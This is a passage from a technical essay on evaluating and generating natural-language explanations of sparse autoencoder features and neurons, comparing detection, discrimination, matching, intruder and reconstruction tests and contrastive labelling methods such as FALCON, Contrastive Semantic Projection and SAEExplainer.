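Using similar texts is convenient because nobody has to work out which other units they activate, but the result doesn't show which units a reader might confuse with the target. Choosing texts by similarity of meaning could also miss some close neighbours. *DECODE*'s feature for words starting with "sta" needs testing against texts that contain "state", but a sentence about a state government isn't very similar in meaning to one about a railway station.

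Similar negatives can also catch errors in an explanation that already distinguishes its unit from others. "Animate nouns in scientific text" distinguishes the invented unit A from the other three noun units, but it wrongly includes singular nouns. A scientific sentence about a single beetle would reveal this error, but texts that activate the other three units would not.

### The discrimination score

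McCann proposes a test that uses other units directly. For a unit f with explanation E, it starts with the k units whose activating texts overlap most with f's. For each of these neighbours g, it draws m pairs of texts. One text in each pair, t⁺, activates f but not g, and the other, t⁻, activates g but not f. A judge J reads the explanation and estimates how likely each text is to activate the unit it describes. The discrimination score is the share of pairs in which t⁺ gets the higher estimate, averaged over the neighbours:

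S(f) = (1/k) · Σ P[ J(t⁺, E) > J(t⁻, E) ]

A score of 1 means the explanation always favours its own unit's texts. McCann expects a label that is equally true of both units to score about 0.5.

McCann estimates that a discrimination score with the suggested settings of eight neighbours and four pairs per neighbour takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a detection score. That seems too high. The 32 pairs contain 64 texts, while Paulo and colleagues used 200 texts per feature for detection, so by that count discrimination requires reading about a third as many texts. Finding the neighbours in an SAE with 16,384 features means comparing about 134 million pairs of features, but this doesn't require a language model.

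McCann did not run the score with a judge, so it is worth trying the formula on a few cases.

Ties are the easiest problem to fix, by counting each one as half a success, as AUC normally does. The formula gives credit only when t⁺ gets a strictly higher estimate. If the judge gives 95% to both a café review and a brewing guide, "coffee" gets no credit for the pair. A label that always produced ties would score 0 and look worse than guessing. If 20 of the 32 pairs are ties and t⁺ gets the higher estimate in nine of the other 12, the formula gives 9/32, or 0.28. Counting ties as half gives (9 + 10)/32, or 0.59. Exact ties should be rare if the estimates come from the probabilities inside a language model, but common if the model writes them out as round percentages.

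The score can be undefined when units are nested. In the earlier example of a unit for 100 texts about dogs and another for the ten about poodles, no text activates the poodle unit alone, so there are no pairs to score. But this case needs testing, because an explainer could easily label the poodle unit "dogs".

A simple alternative is to collect all the texts on which exactly one of the two units fires and to count how often the explanation makes the right prediction about f. Here there are 90 such texts, about dogs that aren't poodles. For the poodle unit, "dogs" is wrong about all 90 and scores 0, while "poodles" scores 1. For the dog unit, the scores are the other way round. With the error rates e(f) and e(g), and d for the share of texts on which the units disagree, this score is

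1/2 + (e(g) − e(f)) / (2d)

so it is the earlier margin between the two error rates, put on a scale from 0 to 1. If each unit sometimes fires without the other, it is better to score the two kinds of text separately and average the results. Otherwise a vague label would look good for whichever unit fires more often. Units that always fire together produce no texts to test, and the evaluator can leave such a pair out, since no account of when they fire could separate them.

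Averaging over neighbours can hide a failure. A label that perfectly separates its unit from seven neighbours, but can't separate it from the eighth, scores (7 + 0.5)/8, or 0.94. Reporting both the average and the lowest score for any neighbour would reveal the failure.

An inaccurate explanation can also get a high discrimination score. If the café unit were labeled "restaurants", a judge would probably rate café reviews above brewing guides, so the label would score well even though most texts about restaurants don't activate the unit. McCann therefore presents discrimination as an addition to detection.

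### How much the choice of texts matters

With only 32 pairs, a useless label that makes each comparison a coin toss will score between about 0.33 and 0.67 in 95% of tests. Detecting a modest improvement between two labels for the same unit would require several times as many pairs.

Existing scores suffer from this kind of noise. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features rather than from the random draw of texts. For detection with random negatives, lasting differences accounted for 18% of the variation on one model and 7% on the other. When the researchers reworded the explanations and kept the texts fixed, lasting differences accounted for 82% and 93%. Detection therefore responds much more to what an explanation means than to its exact wording, as it should, but a feature's score from a single draw depends mostly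 on which texts were drawn.

For detection on the larger model, the choice of corpus accounted for 50% of the variation in scores, compared with 11% for the type of SAE. Some of the corpus effect may reflect real differences in how features behave, because a feature for legal language rarely activates on computer code.

A discrimination score also depends on the choice of neighbours, which may change with the corpus. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation with new random draws before interpreting it. They ask that differences that persist across draws account for at least half the variation, and that the lists of top-scoring features overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. It would be sensible to hold a discrimination score to the same standard, because harder negatives don't guarantee a more stable score.

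### Dividing by the number of shared labels

McCann also proposes collision-adjusted detection, a correction that requires no further judging. It divides a unit's detection score by the number of units with exactly the same label. If "plural nouns" has a detection score of 0.90 for one of the 101 features with that label, the adjusted score is 0.90/101, or about 0.009.

An explainer can defeat this correction by numbering its labels. The labels "plural nouns 1" through "plural nouns 101" are all different, so each keeps its full score, although the numbers add no information about the features. Accidental rewording has the same effect. Of the 157 coffee labels in Llama 3.1 8B, 119 occur only once, so the correction wouldn't lower their scores, even where they mean the same thing. Numbering wouldn't improve a discrimination score, because a judge can't tell from a text whether it belongs to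 unit 1 or unit 2.

The correction can also rank labels in the wrong order. A useless label that no other unit has keeps its chance-level detection score of 0.5, while a good label with a score of 0.9 drops to 0.45 if two units share it. This penalty is too harsh, particularly if the two units behave alike and should have the same label. Counting shared labels is a reasonable way to find groups of units that need a closer look, but a poor way to grade individual explanations.

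McCann's formal argument for replacing detection is the invariance proposition, the earlier proof about units with the same explanation and identical activity on the test texts. But a discrimination score couldn't separate such units either, because no test text activates one without the other. The five coffee units are a better argument, because they could all have the label "coffee" and a detection score of 99.75% even if no text ever activated two of them at once.

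### Choosing the unit from several candidates

A matching test measures whether a reader can find the unit from its explanation. The reader gets one explanation and k sets of example texts, each from a different unit, and chooses the set that the explanation describes. A reader who guesses is right 1/k of the time. If the candidates are the five coffee units, a reader with only the label "coffee" should do no better than chance, about 20%. If the other four candidates are random units, the same reader should almost always be right.

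The reference game that Leask and colleagues played with GPT-4o-mini is a matching test on units. Its distractors were random, and it used descriptions of a feature's parts instead of an ordinary label. A stricter test would use the target's closest neighbours as distractors and have people check some of the choices.

Matching is harder than the pairwise comparisons in a discrimination score. Suppose a scorer using an explanation picks the right text 90% of the time against each of seven neighbours. If those comparisons were independent, the scorer would be right in all seven only 0.9⁷, or 48%, of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, because a text that clearly fits the explanation tends to be chosen in every comparison, and using several example texts per unit would raise it further. Even so, an explanation with a discrimination score of 0.9 might lead to the right match only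 half to two thirds of the time.

The example texts should be ones the explainer hasn't seen. Otherwise an explanation could succeed by mentioning a memorable name from one of them. It would also help to let readers answer "several fit" or "none fits", much as the network that Boleda and colleagues trained could flag a noun that didn't pick out exactly one picture. "Several fit" suggests that the label is too broad for these candidates, and "none fits" suggests that it is wrong.

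A researcher can get much of the same information without asking anyone to compare sets of texts. To compare metrics, Oikarinen and colleagues took neurons whose function was known, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, and scored every neuron against every candidate explanation. They then measured how consistently each metric ranked correct pairs above incorrect ones. On a scale where guessing gets about 0 and a perfect metric gets 1, correlation scored 0.88, overlap 0.81, balanced accuracy 0.80 and recall 0.67.

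The same grid of scores could also test explanations, by checking whether each explanation's own unit scores higher than the neighbouring units. The judge would apply each explanation once to a shared pool of texts, and ordinary code would compare the judge's answers with each unit's activity. This is also a matching test, but it measures what a judge could work out from many texts, whereas a person browsing a directory will look at only a few.

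### Intruders and forced choices

If readers fail a matching test, the label may be too vague, or the units may have no pattern that anyone could recognise. Removing the label from the test helps to distinguish these possibilities. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) does this with intruder detection. The reader sees five short texts, four of which activate a feature at a similar strength, and has to find the one that doesn't. A random guess is right 20% of the time.

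The researchers did the task themselves for 56 features from a small language model and were right 65% of the time on average, rising to 78% for the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5 found mostly the same features easy (a rank correlation of 0.85 with the researchers' scores). Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, averaged only 27%. A weak judge can therefore make recognisable features look meaningless, which is a risk for any test with difficult negatives.

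The results depend on how similar the intruder is to the other texts. The intruder activates a different feature, but that feature needn't resemble the one being tested, so the intruder may be as easy to spot as a text about tax law among four about coffee. In a variation, all five texts activated the same feature, and the intruder differed only in how strongly it did so. Llama 3.1 70B then succeeded 51% of the time at best, when it had to find one weakly activating text among four of the strongest. When the intruder was a strongly activating text among weak ones, the model succeeded about 13% of the time, which is below chance.

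The intruder task would be a useful complement to matching if the intruder came from a close neighbour. If readers can spot a brewing guide among four café reviews but can't use the labels to choose between the two units, the labels are at fault. If they can't spot it, better wording may not help much, although an explanation can point out a pattern that people miss in four short examples.

In similar forced-choice tests by Borowski, Zimmermann and their colleagues, which Paulo and Belrose describe, people see two images and have to say which one strongly activates a unit in a vision model. Guessing succeeds half the time. A unit counts as interpretable if people are usually right and agree with one another. Oikarinen and colleagues treat Zimmermann's version as roughly equivalent to AUC, which detected overly broad labels for only 59% of neurons. Using an image that activates a neighbouring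 unit as the alternative would make the task harder and turn it into a visual version of McCann's pairs.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that needs much less compute, in which a small model measures whether activating texts resemble one another more than they resemble random ones. Its scores correlated at only 0.48 with human accuracy on the intruder task. It did only slightly better than chance at separating texts that activate the same feature at different strengths, except with the strongest activations. They suspect that it gives too little weight to the word on which the feature fires. Telling close neighbours apart often depends on that word.

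### Recovering the activity from the text

The strictest test of whether a text identifies something inside a model is to reconstruct that thing from the text. A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, does this for the model's whole activity at one layer and token rather than for a single unit. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe how it works. One copy of the model turns the activity h, a list of numbers, into a short English description. A second copy reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original numbers. Training rewards descriptions that bring ĥ close to h. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

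1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where E is an average over many examples and h̄ is the average activity. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means doing no better than always answering h̄. Autoencoders for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

The same idea could work for a single unit. A network would estimate the unit's decoder direction from an explanation, and the explanation would pass if the estimate was closer to that direction than to any other unit's in the SAE. An SAE with 16,384 features would give the test 16,384 candidates.

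Šekrst and Geld object that recovery shows only that a text contains enough information to identify the activity, not that the text is a true description of it. The objection is strong because the two networks train together and could in principle develop a private code. "Layer 12, feature 4051" would be an ideal explanation by this standard if the second network had learned the numbering. In practice, the networks first learn from summaries written by Claude, and a penalty discourages the first network from drifting from that style. This keeps the descriptions readable but doesn't test whether they are true.

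One experiment suggests that the words have their ordinary meaning. A description of Claude's activity at a line break in a poem mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", reconstructed the activity from both versions and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This result would be unlikely if the words were a private code, but it provides little evidence about the description's other claims.

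Recovery scores can also overstate the quality of a reconstruction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that about 99.9% of the variation in Qwen-2.5-7B's activity lies along a single direction. The paper's sparse autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variation but left 33% of the variation outside that direction unexplained. A text-based reconstruction of such a model's activity could likewise get most of its score from one direction that has little to do with what distinguishes one text from another.

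*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) corrects for similarity that all reconstructions share. It measures the cosine between each reconstruction and its own activity, then compares this with the average cosine for mismatched pairs, called the floor:

(cosine − floor) / (1 − floor)

If the cosine is 0.95 and the floor is 0.90, the corrected score is only 0.5. But if the mismatched activity used for the floor comes from random texts, the floor is as easy to beat as random negatives are in a detection test. For a café review, the one-word description "coffee" would beat that floor, but it might fail if the mismatched activity came from a brewing guide.

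The study also judges whether each claim in an explanation is true of the activity and grounded in it. This is useful because one informative phrase may be enough for a good reconstruction even if the rest of the text is invented. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) reverses the direction of a matching test by ranking a fixed list of candidate concepts against the model's activity. It then swaps in different activity to check that the ranking changes.

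A judge can also penalise vagueness directly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) instructs its judge to give almost no credit to statements that are true but empty, such as "this is a text about a topic". A judge that applied the same rule to unit labels would mark down "words" or "various nouns". It would probably still accept "coffee", because that label sounds specific to a judge that doesn't know about the other four units.

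## Explainers that are shown what to rule out

An explainer that reads only one unit's activating texts is in the same position as that judge, so several researchers have given explainers something to contrast with those texts.

Nearly all of these explainers are shown lookalikes, inputs that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the unit. The alternative is to show the explainer inputs that activate neighbouring units, which is closer to the task as Dale and Reiter defined it.

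Lookalikes show where a unit stops firing. If an explainer is shown reviews that activate the café unit and a brewing guide that doesn't, it has a reason to write "cafés" instead of "coffee". That description would also distinguish the café unit from the brewing unit, but only by luck, because nobody checked which other units the guide activates. If the lookalikes were all about tea, "coffee" would still seem right. No choice of lookalikes can distinguish two units that fire on the same inputs but affect the model differently.

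### FALCON

*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced lookalikes with FALCON, a system for labelling features of vision models. FALCON takes the images that activate a feature most strongly and crops each one to the part that activates it. It then finds the five captions in a large collection that best match each crop, and scores the words in those captions. For one feature, the top words were "white" (0.37), "dog" (0.30) and "shaggy" (0.29), while "komondor", a breed with a corded white coat, scored 0.20.

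FALCON then looks for images that barely activate the feature but activate the model's other features much as the activating images do. It captions these lookalikes too and discards any word that appears in both lists. In the example, this removes "white" and "dog" and leaves "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded".

As in the Incremental Algorithm, a word stays in the description only if it rules something out. The result has the same weakness as the shortest description of unit A, because it can omit "dog", which matters for predicting when the feature fires. Without "komondor", a reader might expect the feature to fire on winter coats.

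FALCON also works for only a minority of features. Only about 20% had more than ten strongly activating images, and for some of those features the images had no recognisable theme. One feature fired on both mushrooms and water towers. Kalibhat and colleagues found that images activating two such features at once had more in common, so they turned to explaining groups of features.

### Contrastive Semantic Projection

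*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) returned to single neurons and replaced FALCON's all-or-nothing deletion with a gradual one. Its main example is a neuron that fires on cartons. Cats often sit in cartons, so a system that is shown only the images that activate the neuron most strongly may label it "cat".

The method pairs each strongly activating image with a lookalike. It uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text as directions in the same space, to find the most similar image that activates the neuron less than average. For a photo of a cat in a carton, a good lookalike would be a photo of a cat without a carton.

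The pairs have two uses, one of which is to suggest labels. A vision-language model receives a grid of nine activating images and a grid of their lookalikes, and lists three things that appear in every activating image and in none of the lookalikes. For the carton neuron, its suggestions include "carton" and "cat in carton".

The other use is to choose among candidate labels. Let e⁺ be the CLIP direction of an activating image and e⁻ that of its lookalike, both of length 1. The method computes

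v = e⁺ − γ (e⁺ · e⁻) e⁻

which removes some of what the two images share. The number γ sets how much, from nothing at 0 to everything along the lookalike's direction at 1. The method adds up the results for all the pairs, giving more weight to images that activate the neuron strongly, and picks the label whose direction fits the total best.

Suppose "carton" and "cat" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the picture of a cat in a carton is

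e⁺ = 0.6 · carton + 0.8 · cat

Without a lookalike, "cat" scores 0.8 and "carton" scores 0.6, so the label is "cat". If the lookalike is "cat" alone, e⁺ · e⁻ is 0.8. Setting γ = 1 then removes the cat part and leaves only 0.6 · carton. With γ = 0.5, "cat" scores 0.4, which is still below "carton". Any γ above 0.25 gives the right label, "carton".

### Results on photographs and skin lesions

Lookalikes made the suggested labels more varied. For 200 SAE features with three labels each, the vision-language models produced an average of 529 different labels out of 600, compared with 390 when they saw only activating images. The average label length also grew from 10.7 to 13.1 characters. For one feature that fired on pictures of women, the lookalikes mostly showed men, and the new labels consistently mentioned women instead of general human activity. With lookalikes, all but one of the vision-language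 models produced labels that better predicted the features' activity.

This result bears most directly on collisions, but as the coffee labels showed, different wording doesn't guarantee that a reader can tell the features apart.

Bouanani and colleagues tested the choice of labels on 200 units from each of four networks. Like Kopf and colleagues, they used an image generator to make pictures of what each label describes. They measured how strongly these pictures activated the unit, as a percentage of its highest activation on real images. The table shows their results averaged over the four networks. SemanticLens, the method they extended, uses no lookalikes. Linear Explanations fits labels to a unit's whole range of activity.

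| Method of choosing | Standard label list | Plus labels suggested from activating images | Plus labels suggested with lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 35.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 |
| Linear Explanations | 37.1 | 40.2 | 40.1 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38.5 | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection (γ = 1) | 40.9 | 43.9 | 45.0 |

The projection helped most with objects that usually appear with something else. It labelled one feature "spider web" where other methods chose "spider" or "garden spider". Better candidates also helped, but in the table, most of that gain appears to come from having a vision-language model suggest labels at all. Lookalikes added about one more point. Linear Explanations did best on a different test, which measured the correlation between a unit's activity and how well each image fits the unit's label.

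None of these tests involves neighbouring units. One of them compares the drawings with 500 random photographs, so a broad label can still pass.

The projection can also remove too much. One feature fired on elephants, and its lookalikes were other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting what they shared removed most of the animal meaning, so the method chose "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, it chose "African elephant".

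The same problem was much worse for skin lesions. Bouanani and colleagues applied the method to 64 features of a medical vision model, with candidate labels from GPT-5.2. Activating images and lookalikes had an average cosine similarity of 0.96. For a pair with that similarity, full projection leaves a vector of length √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28.

With labels suggested from lookalikes, full projection reached a correlation of 0.216 between label and activity, below CLIP-Dissect's 0.229. Half-strength projection reached 0.253, the highest of all, though its lead over CLIP-Dissect is barely larger than the standard error of either figure. In one case the method found a pattern that others missed. It chose the label "longitudinal nail streaks", while the other methods described how the photographs had been taken, which was equally true of the lookalikes.

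When the researchers varied γ, the best value was between 0.9 and 1 for both networks tested on ordinary photographs and about 0.5 for skin lesions, so it needs tuning for each kind of data. Tuning matters for telling units apart because the closest neighbours fire on very similar inputs, and full projection is most likely to discard something a reader needs when the inputs are that similar.

### Contrasts in text

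The use of lookalikes is less developed for language models. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives its explainer ten random activating phrases and ten random non-activating ones. This contrast is weak because random phrases are rarely close to the boundary between what activates and what doesn't. Delphi's documentation, *Automated Interpretability*, describes an explainer that also gets both kinds of example in one prompt. It also describes a search for non-activating texts that are close in meaning to the activating ones.

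Delisle and Tan come closer to using neighbours. Some of the negatives in their detection tests are texts that activate a feature with a similar decoder direction but not the feature being tested. However, they give these texts only to the judge, and the explainer still writes from the activating examples of one feature. MILAN's penalty for common descriptions does affect which description it chooses, but the penalty gives close neighbours no more weight than other neurons.

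### Training on whether an explanation works

*SAEExplainer*, by He and colleagues, learns from feedback on its explanations instead of from contrasting examples. It is a language model that receives a feature's decoder direction as an extra signal inside its own activity and writes an explanation. After a warm-up on thousands of Neuronpedia's explanations, its training proceeds as follows:

1. For each new feature, the explainer writes six candidate explanations.
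2. Another language model writes four texts to fit each candidate.
3. The candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its four texts.
4. The researchers pair the best candidate with a worse one, usually the strongest of those that score at least 15% lower, and train the explainer to prefer the better of the two.

They then repeat the process with the improved explainer. For a feature about naval history, the warm-up version wrote "references to naval ships and their specifications". In a separate test, none of the texts written from this label activated the feature strongly. The final version's label mentioned shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy, and all the texts written from it activated the feature strongly. In the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 58% of texts written from the final explainer's labels did so, compared with 34% for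 Neuronpedia's default explanations and 56% for Claude's.

The feedback doesn't involve any other feature. Suppose one in four texts written for the label "coffee" is about a café. The chance that at least one of four texts activates the café feature is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, so "coffee" will often score about as well as "cafés". The training also rewards labels that are too narrow, since naming one strong trigger is enough for a high score. He et al. found a similar problem when they raised the number of candidates from two to ten. The texts activated the features more reliably, but the explanations became worse at describing how the features affect the model's output.

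### What the collision test counts

He and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests for collisions. They took 2,000 features that they had not used in training, which form about two million pairs, and measured two similarities for each pair, one between the decoder directions and one between the explanations. Their appendix defines the collision rate as

(distant pairs with similar explanations) / (all distant pairs)

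A pair is distant if the similarity of its directions is in the lowest 10% of all pairs. Its explanations count as similar if their similarity is in the highest 10%. The rate was 15.92% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.66% for Claude's and 3.74% for *SAEExplainer*'s.

If explanations were unrelated to directions, the rate would be 10%, so Neuronpedia's default labels did worse than randomly assigned labels would have. One possible reason is that the lowest cosines are negative, and features that push the model in opposite directions may still concern the same subject.

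This test counts pairs of features that have similar labels but dissimilar directions. It would probably never count the café and brewing units, because their directions are too similar. If the cut-off for "similar" comes from each explainer's own labels, as the definition suggests, 10% of all pairs will have similar labels whatever the explainer writes. A lower rate among distant pairs then requires a higher rate among the rest. On that assumption, the rate among the rest is 9.3% for Neuronpedia and 10.7% for *SAEExplainer*. Some of this increase is desirable, since features that behave alike should have similar labels, but the rate can't show whether close neighbours became easier or harder to tell apart.

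A second measure, the average similarity of explanations for distant pairs, avoids this problem. It fell from 0.475 to 0.383, so these explanations did become more distinct.

He and colleagues give only one example involving close neighbours. Their explainer describes one feature as firing on "has" and its neighbour as firing on "have" in various forms, particularly "have" and "had". Neuronpedia's label for the first, "phrases indicating possession or ownership", fits both. The new labels are better, though "has" is itself a form of "have", so the second label could also fit the first feature. A discrimination score for all 2,000 features and their nearest neighbours would show whether the example is typical.

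### Describing what a unit promotes

If two features fire on the same plural nouns but one promotes "are" and the other promotes "were", only a description of their effects can distinguish them. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) introduced two ways to write explanations from a feature's effects.

The cheaper one, VocabProj, computes

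w = W · LayerNorm(d)

where d is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its activity into a score for every possible next token. The explainer sees the 50 tokens with the highest scores in w and the 50 with the lowest. The other method, TokenChange, fixes the feature at a high value while the model reads 32 random prompts, and records which tokens' scores change most.

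One of their features fires mainly on competitive business text and promotes the idea of war. Neither fact describes the feature well alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

The researchers compared the input and output descriptions of 100 SAE features whose descriptions had passed their tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description. For the remaining 36%, the two covered different aspects of the feature, and here the output is most likely to supply a new property. For example, one feature fires on political events but promotes words for days, weeks and months. If a second feature also fired on political events but promoted the names of politicians, labels that included the output would distinguish the two.

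Describing an SAE feature's inputs and outputs leaves little out, since two features with the same activity and direction are functionally identical. But VocabProj captures only the direct effect of d on the next token. It works less well in early layers, where features act mostly through later layers. Some effects, such as tracking a word's position, are also hard to express as a list of tokens.

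Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested output descriptions by strengthening a feature while the model wrote, then asking a judge which of three sets of texts matched the description. The other two sets came from random features, so this is another test with easy distractors. Output descriptions usually did better than input descriptions on this test, but worse at predicting what activates the feature. Combining the two generally did best on both. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) applies a similar idea to images. It gives a vision-language model a blank white picture, strengthens one feature, and has the model describe the picture.

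### Agents that run experiments

An explainer can also create its own contrasts. *SAGE*, by Han and colleagues, uses GPT-5 to write four hypotheses about a feature, including at least one about what should not activate it. The system writes sentences to test each hypothesis, measures the feature's activity on them, and accepts, rejects or revises the hypothesis. For a feature that Neuronpedia linked to locks in multithreaded programs, the tests included "He turned the lock on the door." The feature didn't respond, and the final explanation explicitly excludes ordinary uses of "lock".

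In all twelve layers tested, explanations from *SAGE* were better than Neuronpedia's for writing new texts that activate the feature. The success rate rose from 0.75 to 0.97 in one layer of Gemma 2 2B and from 0.12 to 0.67 in one layer of GPT-OSS-20b. Improvements in predicting activity on existing texts were smaller. The individual figures are rough because each layer had only ten features.

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, use a similar loop for vision models. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator produces images of it, and the score is the neuron's average activation on those images. They left control images out of the score partly because the usual comparison with them often reaches its maximum and so can't distinguish between good candidates. Control images of what activates neighbouring neurons would be harder to outscore.

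These agents can over-describe. One agent in *automating interpretability with agents 2* used 89 words, listing weekdays and time expressions, to describe a feature that 14 words would have covered.

None of these loops checks whether neighbouring features also fire on the test sentences, although for SAE features this would take almost no extra compute. Running one sentence through the model and its SAE gives the activity of every feature in that SAE. An agent that wrote a sentence about a café could see from the same run that the brewing unit had also fired.

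### An explainer built on the Incremental Algorithm

One could combine these pieces with the Incremental Algorithm. Such an explainer might work like this:

1. Retrieve about 20 neighbours, using decoder directions, overlapping texts and similar explanations. For each one, collect texts that activate either it or the target, but not both.
2. List candidate properties. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, already have a language model split a broad explanation of a neuron into single conditions that a test could refute. VocabProj could add properties of the output.
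3. Go through the properties in a fixed order. Add one if it separates the target from at least one remaining neighbour on, say, 80% of their texts, then remove the neighbours it separates. For output properties, compare the tokens that the two units promote.
4. Test the result on new texts, including lookalikes. Restore any skipped property that clearly improves prediction.
5. List the neighbours that no property could rule out.

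Unit A, again, fires on plural animate nouns in scientific text and promotes "are". Suppose the model has two more units that fire on exactly the same nouns, one that promotes "were" and one that is identical to A. With domain first in the order, step 3 picks "scientific text" and "animate" and skips "plural", as before. Adding "promotes 'are'" then rules out the unit that promotes "were". Step 4 restores "plural" because readers need it for prediction. The label becomes "plural animate nouns in scientific text; promotes 'are'", with a note that one other unit fits it equally well.

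The note matters because an ordinary label doesn't show whether it is unique. Such notes would also give researchers a list of pairs to examine for faults in the SAE, such as concepts split without a clear boundary.

The amount of judging seems manageable. With 15 properties, ten texts for each of 20 neighbours and 100 texts for the target, a judge would make at most 4,500 decisions per unit, about 22 times as many as in a detection test with 200 texts. It would usually need fewer, since step 3 can stop once no neighbours remain, and a judge could assess several properties in one reading.

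Nobody has built this explainer, and several parts of it could fail. There is no tested order of preference for properties of units. The search for neighbours could miss a feature that has absorbed part of the target's concept, as the feature for "short" absorbed part of "starts with S". Ten texts per neighbour may be too few for a reliable decision, and the threshold of 80% is arbitrary. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that language models are better at proposing alternatives than at judging them, and step 3 depends on judging them. The labels could also be too long to be useful, especially in SAEs where most features have several close neighbours.

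A fair test would compare three explainers on the same units, with the same limit on length. One would see only activating texts, another would also see lookalikes, and the last would see texts from neighbouring units. Readers would use each label to predict the unit's activity and to pick the unit out from its closest neighbours. If the labels made with lookalikes worked as well as those made with neighbours' texts, searching for neighbours wouldn't be worth the effort.
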